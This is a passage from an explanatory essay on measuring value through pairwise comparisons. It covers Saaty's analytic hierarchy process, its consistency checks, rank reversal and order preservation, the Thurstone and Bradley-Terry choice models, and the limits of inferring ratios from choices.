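We can easily find the weights by repetition. If we start with equal weights and add up each row, we get 7, 4.5 and 1.58, or 0.535, 0.344 and 0.121 as shares of the total. If we multiply each column by its new weight and add up the rows again, the shares become 0.560, 0.319 and 0.121. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at 0.558, 0.320 and 0.122.

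According to these weights, A is 1.75 times as valuable as B, B is 2.62 times as valuable as C, and A is 4.58 times as valuable as C. The evaluator had directly judged A to be 4 times as valuable as C, but the other two answers implied a ratio of 6, which is 1.5 times as large. The method spreads the correction evenly over the three answers, changing each by a factor of about 1.14.

### How much inconsistency is too much?

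If the answers were perfectly coherent, λ would equal the number of items, n. Any contradiction makes it larger. In the example it is 3.018. Saaty's consistency index is

CI = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1),

which here is 0.018 ÷ 2, or about 0.009. Saaty shows that, for small errors, twice the index is the variance of the proportional errors in the answers. That gives a typical error of about 14 percent, in line with the correction above.

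To judge whether an index is high, Saaty compares it with the average index of matrices filled with random numbers from the scale. In a sample of 500 such matrices for each size, the average was 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.49 for ten. Dividing 0.009 by 0.58 gives a consistency ratio of about 0.016. The usual rule is to accept a ratio up to 0.1 and ask people to reconsider their answers if it is higher.

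R. W. Saaty defends the limit of 0.1 by arguing that inconsistency should matter ten times less than consistency, but that people need some of it, because new knowledge couldn't otherwise change their preferences. This supports tolerating some inconsistency, but it hardly shows that the limit should be 10 percent instead of 5 or 20.

The limit is also lenient for three items. If the evaluator keeps her answers of 2 and 3, the consistency ratio stays below 0.1 as long as her direct answer for A and C is between about 2.2 and 16.6. On the nine-point scale, every whole number from 3 to 9 passes.

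Other researchers have proposed different indices. Koczkodaj's index measures only the least consistent set of three items, so a single absurd answer isn't averaged out by many good ones. For the evaluator's answers, the index is 1 − 4/6, or one third.

### Least squares on logarithms

A simpler way to get the weights is to choose those whose ratios are as close as possible to the answers on a logarithmic scale. Let a(i,j) be the answer for item i over item j, and let b(i) be the logarithm of item i's weight. We want to minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

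(ln a(i,j) − b(i) + b(j))².

At the minimum, the errors in all the comparisons that involve item i must add up to zero. Otherwise we could improve the fit by moving b(i) up or down. So for each item,

Σ [ln a(i,j) − b(i) + b(j)] = 0, summing over j.

Only differences between the b's matter, so we can require that they add up to zero. With n items, this leaves

b(i) = (1/n) × Σ ln a(i,j).

The average logarithm of a row is the logarithm of its geometric mean. So each item's weight is the geometric mean of its row, divided by the sum of all the rows' geometric means so that the weights add up to 1. For the evaluator's matrix, the geometric means are 2.00, 1.14 and 0.44, which again give weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The two methods always agree for three items, but they can differ for four or more.

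R. W. Saaty favours the eigenvector method over least squares because it takes account of every indirect chain of comparisons, and warns that approximating the eigenvector can change the ranking. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024) list several objections to the eigenvector method in *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. One, from 1979, is that the results can depend on whether people say how many times more valuable or how many times less valuable something is. Least squares doesn't have this problem because it uses the logarithms of the ratios, and the logarithm of 1/4 is minus the logarithm of 4.

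In practice, the choice matters little. Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, simulated many matrices and found almost no difference in how often the two kinds of weights agreed with the original answers. The better reason to use least squares is that it is ordinary linear regression, which can handle unanswered questions and estimate the weights' uncertainty.

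### Missing pairs and error bars

Suppose the evaluator never compares A with C. Her other two answers still give values in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But if she compares only A with B and C with D, nothing connects the two pairs, so we could multiply the values of C and D by a thousand without contradicting her. Moss (2022) shows in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that regression can estimate all the values if and only if the comparisons connect every item, directly or through others.

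Ranking n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons, but this minimum leaves no way to check whether the answers are consistent. Saaty suggests asking for n comparisons that form a loop, which allows one check. If the answers are badly inconsistent, the person reconsiders the one that is furthest off.

The choice of pairs also affects the size of the errors. Suppose there are 15 items, and each answer has an independent random error of typically a factor of 1.5. If the evaluator compares each item only with the next one, 14 comparisons separate the two ends of the list, and the typical error between them is a factor of about 4.6. If she compares everything with a single reference item, which also takes 14 comparisons, the typical error between any two other items is a factor of about 1.8. With all 105 comparisons, it falls to about 1.2. Comparing everything with one item is efficient, but the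 values will be only as accurate as her understanding of that item.

Ordinary weights show only how items compare with each other. For cases where researchers already know what a few items are worth, *Heuristic Rating Estimation Approach to The Pairwise Comparisons Method* (Kułakowski, 2013) describes a method that keeps those values fixed and estimates the others from them. If A is known to save 100 hours, the evaluator's answers give about 58 hours for B and 22 for C.

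Statisticians worked on graded comparisons long before Saaty. In 1952 Henry Scheffé published an analysis of variance for experiments in which judges say how strongly they prefer one item to another. Moss applies regression to ratios, again assuming random errors in the logarithms:

ln(answer) = b(i) − b(j) + σ × (random error).

σ measures how inconsistent the person's answers are. A σ of 0.87, for example, means a typical answer is off by a factor of about 2.4. Squaring σ gives the geometric consistency index that other researchers use with least squares. The index for the evaluator's three answers is 0.055, well under the recommended limit of 0.31 for three items.

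The regression also gives confidence intervals, which can be wide. One researcher gave Moss's model 36 ratios among 15 pieces of research. The 95 percent interval for the value of Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, relative to a paper on Goodhart's law, ran from about 135 to 150,000. This researcher's σ was 2.22, but it dropped to about 0.87 when Moss removed four unusual answers, so Moss recommends regression methods that give outliers less influence.

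For the evaluator's three projects, the 95 percent interval for A's value relative to B's runs from about 0.15 to 20, even though her consistency ratio of 0.016 looks excellent. The interval is so wide because her three answers determine two ratios, which leaves only one check on their consistency. A single near-match could easily be luck, and the consistency ratio doesn't account for that.

### A copy that changes the winner

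Valerie Belton and Tony Gear raised the most famous objection to the analytic hierarchy process in 1983. Suppose three options have the following scores on three equally important criteria. The ratios between the scores are perfectly consistent, so inconsistency plays no part in this example.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Priority | Priority after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
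| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

B is slightly ahead of A. Adding a fourth option identical to B puts A clearly ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

This happens because the method makes the scores on each criterion add up to 1. Adding the copy raises the total on criterion 1 from 11 to 20, so each point there counts for about half as much as before. The total on criterion 2 rises only from 11 to 12. The copy therefore weakens criterion 1, where B is strong, much more than criterion 2, where A is strong.

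In 1990 the decision theorist James Dyer argued that this makes the method's rankings arbitrary. People judge how important the criteria are without reference to the options, but the method then rescales the options' scores in a way that depends on which options are present. Equal weights on the criteria therefore can't mean the same thing after the copy is added as they did before.

R. W. Saaty defends rank reversal with the example of an investor who considers return and low risk equally important. Tax-free bonds are three times as good as securities on return, and securities are twice as good as bonds on low risk. Bonds score 0.54 overall and securities 0.46. After the investor adds savings accounts, securities score 0.36, savings accounts 0.34 and bonds 0.30. On this view, rescaling acts as an extra criterion that reflects how many other options there are and how good they are. Buyers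 sometimes change which of two cars they prefer after seeing a third, and no established theory shows that they shouldn't.

R. W. Saaty recommends "absolute measurement" for cases such as university admissions, where one option's score shouldn't depend on the other options. People first use ratio judgments to decide how much each grade, such as "excellent" or "average", is worth. They then grade each option separately, much as in absolute scoring, so adding new options can't reverse the ranking of old ones.

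The defence is reasonable for choices in which rarity matters or people learn something from new options. It doesn't work for Belton and Gear's example, because nobody learns anything about A from an exact copy. It also doesn't suit a list of research projects. An evaluator can give a worthless second copy of a dataset a value of zero, but has no reason to change how an existing dataset compares with a literature review.

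One repair, now known as the ideal mode, divides the scores on each criterion by the highest score instead of the total. A then gets 0.67 and B gets 0.70, with or without the copy. But the ranking can still change if a new option is the best on some criterion. If the new option scores 18 on criterion 1 and 1 on the others, the highest score on criterion 1 doubles. B then falls to 0.54, and A ranks first with 0.65. The new option comes third with 0.41.

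Another repair is to multiply scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, an option's value is the geometric mean of its scores, which is 4.16 for A and 4.33 for B. No other option affects these values, so adding or removing options can't reverse the order of A and B. However, multiplication is wrong when benefits add up. A project that saves 1 hour in one field and 9 in another saves 10 in total, while one that saves 4 in each saves only 8, but the second project ranks higher because its geometric mean is 4 and the first project's is 3.

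### What "more important" means

A third repair still adds the weighted scores but changes the weights, because they have to change with the scale of the scores they multiply. Adding the copy of B multiplies the total score on criterion 1 by 20/11, on criterion 2 by 12/11 and on criterion 3 by 27/18. If the criteria's weights are multiplied by the same factors and rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and B is still ahead, by 0.32 to 0.31.

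The question "How much more important is cost than accuracy?" has no definite answer, because cost may matter a lot when one option costs ten times as much as another and hardly at all when they differ by a few dollars. People who answer anyway must be imagining some range of costs, and two people may imagine different ranges.

Swing weighting, a standard technique in decision analysis, makes the ranges explicit. The person imagines an option that is as bad on each criterion as the worst option for that criterion, and chooses which criterion to improve first from its worst level to its best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings relative to it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50.

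Suppose a foundation is choosing between a survey that costs $50,000 and is 70 percent accurate and one that costs $60,000 and is 95 percent accurate. The evaluator says that saving the $10,000 is worth 1.5 times as much as the extra accuracy, so cost gets a weight of 0.6 and accuracy gets 0.4. On each criterion, the worse survey scores 0 and the better one scores 1, which gives the cheaper survey a total of 0.6 and the more accurate one 0.4.

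Now a third survey becomes available that costs $100,000 and is also 95 percent accurate. The $60,000 survey now scores 0.8 on cost, because it is much nearer to the best price than to the worst. If the weights stay the same, it beats the cheap survey 0.88 to 0.6. But the swing in cost is now $50,000. If every dollar counts equally, this swing is worth 7.5 times as much as the swing in accuracy, and the weights should be about 0.88 for cost and 0.12 for accuracy. The cheap survey then wins again, 0.88 to 0.82.

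A swing weight is also a ratio judgment, but it compares two differences with stated endpoints, so it has a meaning even if value has no natural zero. Swing weights take more effort to give, and people may still pay too little attention to the ranges.

### Keeping the order of the answers

In 2008 Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick objected that the weights can contradict what people said even when the consistency ratio is low. They proposed two conditions of order preservation. First, if someone says A is more valuable than B, A should get the higher weight. Second, if someone gives a larger multiplier for A over B than for C over D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's weight to D's.

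In an example from Tu and colleagues, a person judges option 1 to be 2 times as good as option 2, 4 times as good as option 3 and 9 times as good as option 4. The person also judges option 2 to be 3 times as good as option 3 and 7 times as good as option 4, and option 3 to be 5 times as good as option 4. The consistency ratio is only 0.038. The person gave a smaller multiplier for option 1 over option 3 (4) than for option 3 over option 4 (5), but the eigenvector weights reverse this order, with ratios of 3.57 and 3.40 respectively. Geometric means also reverse it.

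Kułakowski, Mazurek and colleagues (2018), in *When is the condition of order preservation met?*, reply that the order changes because of inconsistent answers and small differences between the options. The weights always preserve the order of perfectly consistent answers. For other answers, they prove two guarantees based on the largest factor by which any answer differs from the ratio of the fitted weights. If a multiplier is larger than this factor, the weights will put those two items in the right order. If the ratio between two multipliers is larger than the square of the factor, the weights will keep those multipliers in order too. For the evaluator's three projects, the factor is 1.14 and its square is 1.31. Her closest multipliers, 4 and 3, differ by a factor of 1.33, just above 1.31, so all her answers meet both conditions.

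This reply is only partly right about the four options, because some weights keep every answer in order. One such set is 0.48, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.04, which comes from a method that minimises the largest error. The usual ways of calculating weights broke the order, even though the person's answers allowed it to be kept.

In simulations by Mazurek and Kułakowski, weights from matrices with a consistency index below 0.1 matched about 90 percent of preferences between two items and 96 percent of the orderings between multipliers. Above 0.1, with nine items, the figures were about 81 and 93 percent. Tu and colleagues simulated nearly consistent matrices of nine items, which have 630 pairs of multipliers to order. The eigenvector method got about 74 of them wrong on average. A program designed to minimize these errors still got 46.5 wrong, so inconsistent answers caused most of the errors and the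 method of calculation caused the rest.

Reversing 3.57 and 3.40 hardly matters to someone who accepts that each answer may be 30 percent off. A reversal matters more when the weights contradict a plain preference between two options, because people usually feel surer about which option they prefer than about how strongly they prefer it.

### The limit of nine

In that example, option 1 is 4 times as good as option 3, which is 5 times as good as option 4, so option 1 should be 20 times as good as option 4. But the scale only goes up to 9, so even someone with perfectly coherent opinions has to give inconsistent ratios when a true ratio is higher than that.

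In Saaty's comparison of national wealth, the United States is rated 4 times as wealthy as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union 7 times as wealthy as China. Together these ratios imply that the United States is 28 times as wealthy as China, but the matrix has a 9 because the scale stops at 9. The gap raises the consistency index as if the person had judged badly, though the scale made it unavoidable.

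Saaty's solution is to sort the items into clusters, each with a range narrow enough for the scale. The largest item in one cluster is also the smallest in the next, which links the two. Saaty suggests that people relate atoms to stars this way, through objects of intermediate size. *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) describes clustering as a way to extend the scale's upper limit from 9 to infinity.

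Chaining clusters works in theory, but errors multiply from one cluster to the next. A range of a million to one needs at least seven clusters, because six nines multiplied together make only 531,441. If people overstate the range of each cluster by 20 percent, they will overstate the whole range about 3.6 times. The loudness experiments suggest that such errors need not cancel out, since listeners who doubled a loudness and then tripled the result went well past the level they judged "six times as loud". An open-ended question avoids the chain but requires people to judge a huge ratio directly, and they may be no more accurate at that.

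### Tests against known quantities

Saaty tested the method on things with known values. In the table below, the consistency ratios use the averages from 500 random matrices.

| Items compared | True ratio of largest to smallest | Ratio from the method | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances of six cities from Philadelphia | 18.6 | 14.7 | 0.07 |
| Brightness of four objects, trial 1 | 9.8 | about 12 | 0.14 |
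| Brightness of four objects, trial 2 | 9.8 | about 10 | 0.04 |
| Wealth of seven countries | 9.7 | about 20 | 0.08 |
| Weights of five objects | about 10 | about 10 | 0.04 |

The results look even better as shares of a total, which is how Saaty reports them. For the five objects, which included a typewriter and a radio, the method gave shares of 0.40, 0.29, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.04, and the true shares were 0.39, 0.27, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04. But shares make errors in small items look unimportant. The method gave China 0.021 of the seven countries' wealth when its true share was 0.043, which is an error of only two percentage points but about half of China's wealth.

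The wealth test also shows how contradictory answers can produce a good result. The direct answer was that the United States was 4 times as wealthy as the Soviet Union. The actual ratio of their national products was 1.84, and the method gave 1.86 because the other answers lowered the estimate. The extra comparisons are meant to make this kind of correction, but it's hard to rule out luck with only one matrix. Also, the question was about how strongly each country uses its wealth to gain world influence, which isn't the same as national product.

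The brightness estimates matched the physical amounts of light more closely than expected. The brightest object received about 10 times as much light as the dimmest, so with Stevens's exponent of 0.33, it should have looked only about twice as bright. Saaty suggests that people may have compensated for the objects' distance from the lamp. If so, they were estimating the amount of light from what they knew, rather than reporting how bright the objects looked.

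These are small demonstrations, and Saaty's team supplied some of the judgments. In four of the five, the true range was about ten to one, which suits a nine-point scale. They don't show how well the method would work for research projects whose values differ by a factor of a thousand.

Saaty also compared the nine-point scale with 25 alternatives in five applications by assigning different numbers to the same verbal judgments. The nine-point scale was the most accurate overall, though not always the most consistent. Saaty adds that a good judge does well with any scale, including direct estimation without pairs. The claimed advantage of pairs for less expert judges is that they can see where their judgment is weak. This is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

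The brightness trials show that a matrix can fail the consistency check and still give nearly correct shares. The first trial had a consistency ratio of 0.14, above the limit, but it gave shares of 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, compared with true shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06.

Perfectly consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, someone who squares every true ratio before answering gets a consistency ratio of zero. Saaty proves that consistent answers determine the underlying values only up to an unknown power. He expects the power to be 1 when people rely on knowledge instead of their senses, but this can't be tested from the matrix.

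Saaty says that improving consistency doesn't bring the answer closer to reality, but the method still encourages people to revise their answers until they pass the consistency check. When members of a group disagree, R. W. Saaty proposes trying each disputed answer and keeping the one that makes the whole matrix most consistent. This could reject the one correct answer because it conflicts with several wrong ones.

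Moss, by contrast, advises people not to try to be consistent. An answer calculated from earlier ones adds no information and carries over any mistakes in them. It's better to judge each pair afresh and let the regression average out the errors. Revising an answer still makes sense when a contradiction reveals a typing error or a misread question. But once people have adjusted their answers to make them consistent, a low consistency ratio no longer shows how well they knew their values to begin with.

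## Can ratios be recovered from simple choices between two options?

Saaty and Moss both start from multipliers that people state themselves, but people use number words loosely. Another approach is to ask many times which of two items is better and infer the size of the gap from how often each item wins. A and B are probably close in value if people choose A 55 percent of the time, and probably further apart if they choose A 95 percent of the time. Two standard statistical models turn these percentages into numbers, and one gives each item a strength that looks just like a multiplier.

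### Measuring in units of noise

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days won't always pick the same one. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, supposed that each sample's apparent quality varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. The typical qualities S(A) and S(B) then differ by

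S(A) − S(B) = x × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2 × r × σ(A) × σ(B)).

Here σ(A) and σ(B) measure how much each sample's apparent quality varies, and r is the correlation between the two variations. For example, r is positive if a generous mood makes both samples look better. A bell curve is used to convert the percentage of choices for A into x, which is 0 when people choose A half the time, 0.84 at 80 percent and 2.05 at 98 percent.

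The full formula has many unknowns because every item has its own σ, so Thurstone also gave simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that σ is the same for every item and that r is zero. The gap is then 1.41 × x in units of σ, so an item that wins 80 percent of the time is 1.19 units better than its rival. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* treats this kind of variation as the natural unit of psychological measurement. Thurstone's scale has an arbitrary zero, though, so it is only an interval scale.

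### Strengths and odds

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive strength, v, and proposed that

P(A over B) = v(A) ÷ (v(A) + v(B)).

Ernst Zermelo had published the same model for chess tournaments in the 1920s. If people choose A over B 80 percent of the time, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, so A has 4 times B's strength. These ratios can be multiplied. If people choose B over C 75 percent of the time, B has 3 times C's strength, so A has 12 times C's strength, and people should choose A over C 12 times out of 13, or about 92 percent of the time.

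From the same two percentages, Thurstone's Case V predicts 93.5 percent. It would take thousands of choices to tell the models apart, and the reason they are so similar is that they have the same structure. If u is the logarithm of an item's strength, Bradley and Terry's formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))),

which depends only on the difference between two values, as Thurstone's formula does. Only the assumed shape of the noise is different.

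The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same strengths in 1959 from the assumption that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Psychologists now call this Luce's choice axiom. If people choose A four times as often as B when those are the only options, they should still do so when C is available too. With strengths of 12, 3 and 1, they would choose A 75 percent of the time, B about 19 percent and C about 6 percent. Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that choices that obey the axiom determine everything about the strengths except their unit. The strengths therefore form a ratio scale.

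That appealed to researchers who wanted ratios without asking people to state them. In *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974) considered earlier scales of job prestige essentially arbitrary. They turned to Luce's theory for a ratio scale and tested it on people who compared or ranked occupations.

The axiom is doubtful when some options are near copies. If someone chooses coffee and tea equally often, the axiom implies that adding a second identical cup of coffee will cut tea's share from a half to a third. Yellott considers a more plausible requirement, that going from one cup each of coffee, tea and milk to k cups of each shouldn't change how often people choose coffee. Among models of Thurstone's type with independent noise, only those that also satisfy Luce's axiom always meet this requirement. Copies cause fewer problems when people choose between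 two options at a time, and the axiom then amounts to the rule that odds multiply.

### Fitting strengths to inconsistent choices

Real choices rarely follow that rule exactly. Suppose an evaluator compares each pair of projects A, B and C ten times, and chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C eight times each. Each pair gives a ratio of 4, but the first two ratios together imply that A has 16 times C's strength.

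The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for all 30 choices. Taking its logarithm and setting the slope for each item to zero gives

W(i) = Σ n(i,j) × v(i) ÷ (v(i) + v(j)), summing over j,

where W(i) is the number of times item i won and n(i,j) is the number of times it met item j. In other words, each item's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. A won 16 times, B won 10 and C won 4.

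No simple formula solves these equations, but Zermelo found that repetition works. Start with every strength at 1, and replace each strength with

W(i) ÷ Σ [n(i,j) ÷ (v(i) + v(j))].

After one round, the strengths are 1.6, 1 and 0.4. Repeating the step brings them to a ratio of about 7 to 2.6 to 1. With these strengths, A's expected wins are 7.25 out of 10 against B and 8.75 out of 10 against C, which add up to the 16 wins A actually had.

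The method can't give a finite ratio when one item always wins. If A beats B ten times out of ten, the likelihood of that result is 0.39 for a ratio of 10, 0.91 for a ratio of 100 and 0.99 for a ratio of 1,000. The likelihood keeps rising with the ratio, so the best estimate is infinite. The same thing happens when the items in one group win every comparison with items in another group. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case error has no limit unless researchers assume a maximum gap between items.

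When one option wins every time, a common fix is to add half a win to each side's count. Ten wins out of ten then give a ratio of 10.5 to 0.5, or 21, but a hundred wins out of a hundred give 201, so the ratio mostly reflects how many times the researchers asked. Lopsided results are unstable even when the record isn't perfect. Without the added half wins, 99 wins out of 100 give a ratio of 99, but 98 wins give only 49.

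The comparisons must also connect all the items, as with ratio judgments, but for choices a connection isn't enough. Suppose people compare only A with B and C with D. One ratio judgment between B and C would link the two pairs, but one choice between B and C would not give a finite ratio, because the chosen item would have won every time.

### Careful people produce larger ratios

Suppose, then, that the data are plentiful and the model fits perfectly. Is an item with 4 times the strength 4 times as valuable?

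Imagine that a more careful panel compares the same A and B. Its members have the same values as the original panel but make fewer mistakes, so they choose A 94 percent of the time. The odds are now about 16 to 1. We can describe both panels with

odds of A over B = (value of A ÷ value of B)^k,

where k is larger for people who choose less noisily. If A is really 4 times as valuable as B, the results are as follows.

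| k | Share of choices that go to A | Ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 94% | 16 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 256 |

The strengths equal the values only when k is 1, and k can't be determined from the choices. A panel with k = 2 and a true ratio of 4 would choose the higher-valued option exactly as often as a panel with k = 1 and a true ratio of 16. Shah and colleagues include the noise as a separate quantity in their formulas and assume it is known. In ordinary uses of the Bradley-Terry model, people set it to 1.

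Suppose that a method saves researchers 8,000 hours and a dataset saves them 4,000, so the correct ratio is 2. Evaluators who check the hours will choose the method every time, which makes the model's estimate of the ratio infinite. If they toss a coin instead, the estimate will be 1.

If k is the same for every pair, the order of the items is still right, and so are the relative sizes of the gaps between them on a logarithmic scale. If A has 4 times B's strength and B has 16 times C's, the logarithmic gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, whatever k is. Saaty's method has the same weakness, since perfectly consistent multipliers fix the underlying values only up to an unknown power.

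Even if k were known, the choices would not show whether noise multiplies value or is added to it. The formula with k assumes that noise multiplies value. If noise is instead added, as in Thurstone's model, an item's value is the logarithm of its strength. Three items with strengths of 1, 4 and 16 could therefore be worth 1, 4 and 16 units, or they could be equal steps apart on a scale with no zero, and both descriptions predict the same choices. A similar puzzle arises with loudness and heaviness, where Birnbaum argued that people perceive a difference and exponentiate it to give a ratio, though with choices it is the statistician who exponentiates.

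### Easy to notice or important?

So far k has been the same for every pair. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone showed that when k varies between pairs, equal percentages don't imply equal gaps. In one example, judges compare three handwriting samples, of which A is the easiest to judge and C is the hardest. The apparent quality of B varies 1.5 times as much as that of A, and the apparent quality of C varies 1.5 times as much as that of B. The gap between B and C is also 1.5 times the gap between A and B, yet judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 percent of the time.

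Thurstone thought that assuming equal variation was probably safe for weights that look alike, but unlikely to be right for school essays. The assumption is at least as risky for research projects, because evaluators may agree closely about a routine dataset but disagree widely about a speculative theory.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply a similar objection to the choices that companies use to train AI systems. Suppose one pair of answers differs only in that one has an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better answer in both pairs. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives about the same importance to fixing a spelling error, which briefly irritates a reader, as to avoiding medical advice that might kill someone.

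Thurstone's full formula explains how a trivial improvement can win so often. When two answers are almost identical, anything that makes one look better also makes the other look better, so r is close to 1 and nearly all the noise cancels out. If σ is 1 for every answer and r is 0.995, a gap of 0.2 is enough to win 98 percent of the time. If the answers are unrelated and r is zero, the same win rate takes a gap of 2.8, 14 times as large.

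Comparisons with other answers could expose the problem. Suppose the clean answer beats some third answer 60 percent of the time, and the misspelled one beats it 58 percent of the time. If odds multiply, the clean answer should beat the misspelled one only 52 percent of the time, so a win rate of 98 percent in direct comparisons would show that the model doesn't fit. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for any given pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a percentage. The model has to treat similar answers as if they were repetitions.

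Another of their arguments is less convincing. They asked people how much they would pay for the better of two answers, found that the amounts didn't follow a logistic curve, and counted this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise in judging one pair, and the amounts came from thousands of different pairs. The model doesn't specify how the true gaps between pairs are distributed.

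### Two ways to recover the missing scale

Defenders of choice models can reply that noise isn't always error. If 80 percent of people choose A, perhaps everyone chose carefully and 20 percent prefer B. Thurstone allowed for this in Case II, where each member of a group judges each pair once and variation between people replaces variation within one person. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he later extended the law from weights and shades of grey to people's preferences among nationalities, as a deliberately severe test.

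The percentage of people who prefer one option to another can indicate how much more they value it. Suppose the amounts people would pay to have A instead of B follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. If 80 percent prefer A, people would pay $84 on average to have it instead of B. This average is higher for a more popular item because more people would pay a positive amount for it.

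This reply works only if the researcher knows the $100, because otherwise the answer is still 0.84 of an unknown spread. The reply also depends on the shape of the distribution, and Thurstone warned about groups that "split in some curious way". If 80 people would each pay $10 to have A and the other 20 would each pay $100 to have B, A wins 80 percent of the choices, but its supporters would pay $800 in total and B's would pay $2,000. Nor does the reply help with the spelling error and the medical error, because almost nobody prefers the worse answer in either case.

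An outside anchor is a better solution. A researcher can offer B together with some money and raise the amount until people choose each option half the time. If that takes $200, then A is worth $200 more than B. The careful panel and the noisy panel should both reach 50 percent at $200, even though they started at 94 and 80 percent. Noise changes how steeply the percentage falls as the amount rises, but it needn't change the amount at which the percentage reaches 50.

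This gives a difference in value. To get a ratio, the researcher can instead offer a gamble, varying the chance of winning A until people choose the gamble as often as they choose B for certain. If that happens when the chance is one in five, A is 5 times as valuable as B. Researchers can therefore recover ratios from simple choices, provided that the options include known amounts or probabilities. However, this method takes many more questions, and if people dislike gambling itself, B will look too valuable.

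Researchers can also calibrate a panel on items with known values. If its members choose a project that saves 2,000 hours over one that saves 1,000 hours 80 percent of the time, their choices give a strength ratio of 4 for a true ratio of 2, so k is 2. A strength ratio of 16 between two other projects would then mean a value ratio of 4. This works only if the panel is equally careful about both pairs, which is doubtful when only one pair comes with a count of hours.

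Whitfill and Slocum ask more directly for the amount of money itself, which is a difference judgment. They assume that $5 is worth five times as much as $1 to the person answering, and the people in their study stated amounts without having to pay them.

### When choices go in circles

All these methods assume that each item has a single value. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of values can reproduce these preferences, because A's value would have to be greater than B's, B's greater than C's, and C's greater than A's.

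A few cycles aren't concerning, because they can arise by chance. If three items are equally valuable and someone chooses between each pair at random, the three choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Cycles that persist over many repetitions are more concerning, but a group can produce them even when each member is consistent. For example, if three evaluators rank the projects A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

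One person can do the same with three criteria instead of three people. Suppose project A scores 3 for speed, 1 for accuracy and 2 for ease of use, while B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. Someone who always picks the project that is better on most criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The Bradley-Terry model handles these cases badly. Each item wins as often as it loses, so maximum likelihood gives all three the same strength. The model therefore predicts that each item in a pair will be chosen half the time, when in fact one of them is chosen two times out of three.

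Models that allow cycles add a term for the particular pair:

log odds of A over B = u(A) − u(B) + c(A,B), where c(B,A) = −c(A,B).

In the example, all the u's are equal, and c is 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) for A over B, B over C and C over A. With 15 items there are 105 c's, one for every pair, so the model could fit any data and predict nothing. Practical versions give each item a few hidden traits and calculate c from them. They predict choices better when cycles are real, but they no longer give each item a value that someone could use to divide a budget.

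Asking for multipliers doesn't prevent cycles either. An evaluator might say that A is twice as valuable as B, B twice as valuable as C, and C twice as valuable as A. The geometric means are then all 1, so the three weights are equal, just as with choices. But multipliers, unlike single choices, show how serious the contradiction is. These multipliers have a consistency ratio of 0.43, far above Saaty's limit of 0.1. If all three were 1.1 instead, the consistency ratio would be below 0.01, and the evaluator could reasonably treat the projects as equally valuable.

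### What a multiplier adds

When evaluators state a multiplier, a foundation doesn't have to infer the size of a preference from how often their choices change. This matters most for an evaluator who always chooses according to her values, because her choices reveal only the order of those values, however many times she is asked. Ratio judgments become more informative as noise falls, but Bradley-Terry strengths estimated from choices diverge to infinity.

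Asking for ratios directly reduces the number of questions most when the items differ greatly in value. Even if k were 1, an item worth 1,000 times as much as another would lose only about once in 1,000 choices, so researchers would need several thousand answers to estimate the ratio at all well. A single ratio question gives an estimate, though it may be off by a large factor.

Reading strengths fitted to choices as values requires assuming a particular amount of noise that is the same for every pair. Ratio judgments instead require assuming that an evaluator who says "four times as valuable" does value one option four times as much as the other. The experiments on loudness give good reason to doubt this, but evaluators' use of number words can at least be tested on lengths or working hours. An evaluator can also explain why she said "four times", but not why she chose A 80 percent of the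 time.

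## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Choices between two items don't show how much more valuable one is without extra assumptions, but people might still make them more reliably than they give scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number from each pair. For example, some people estimated the distance between two American cities, while others saw two pairs of cities and chose the pair that was further apart.

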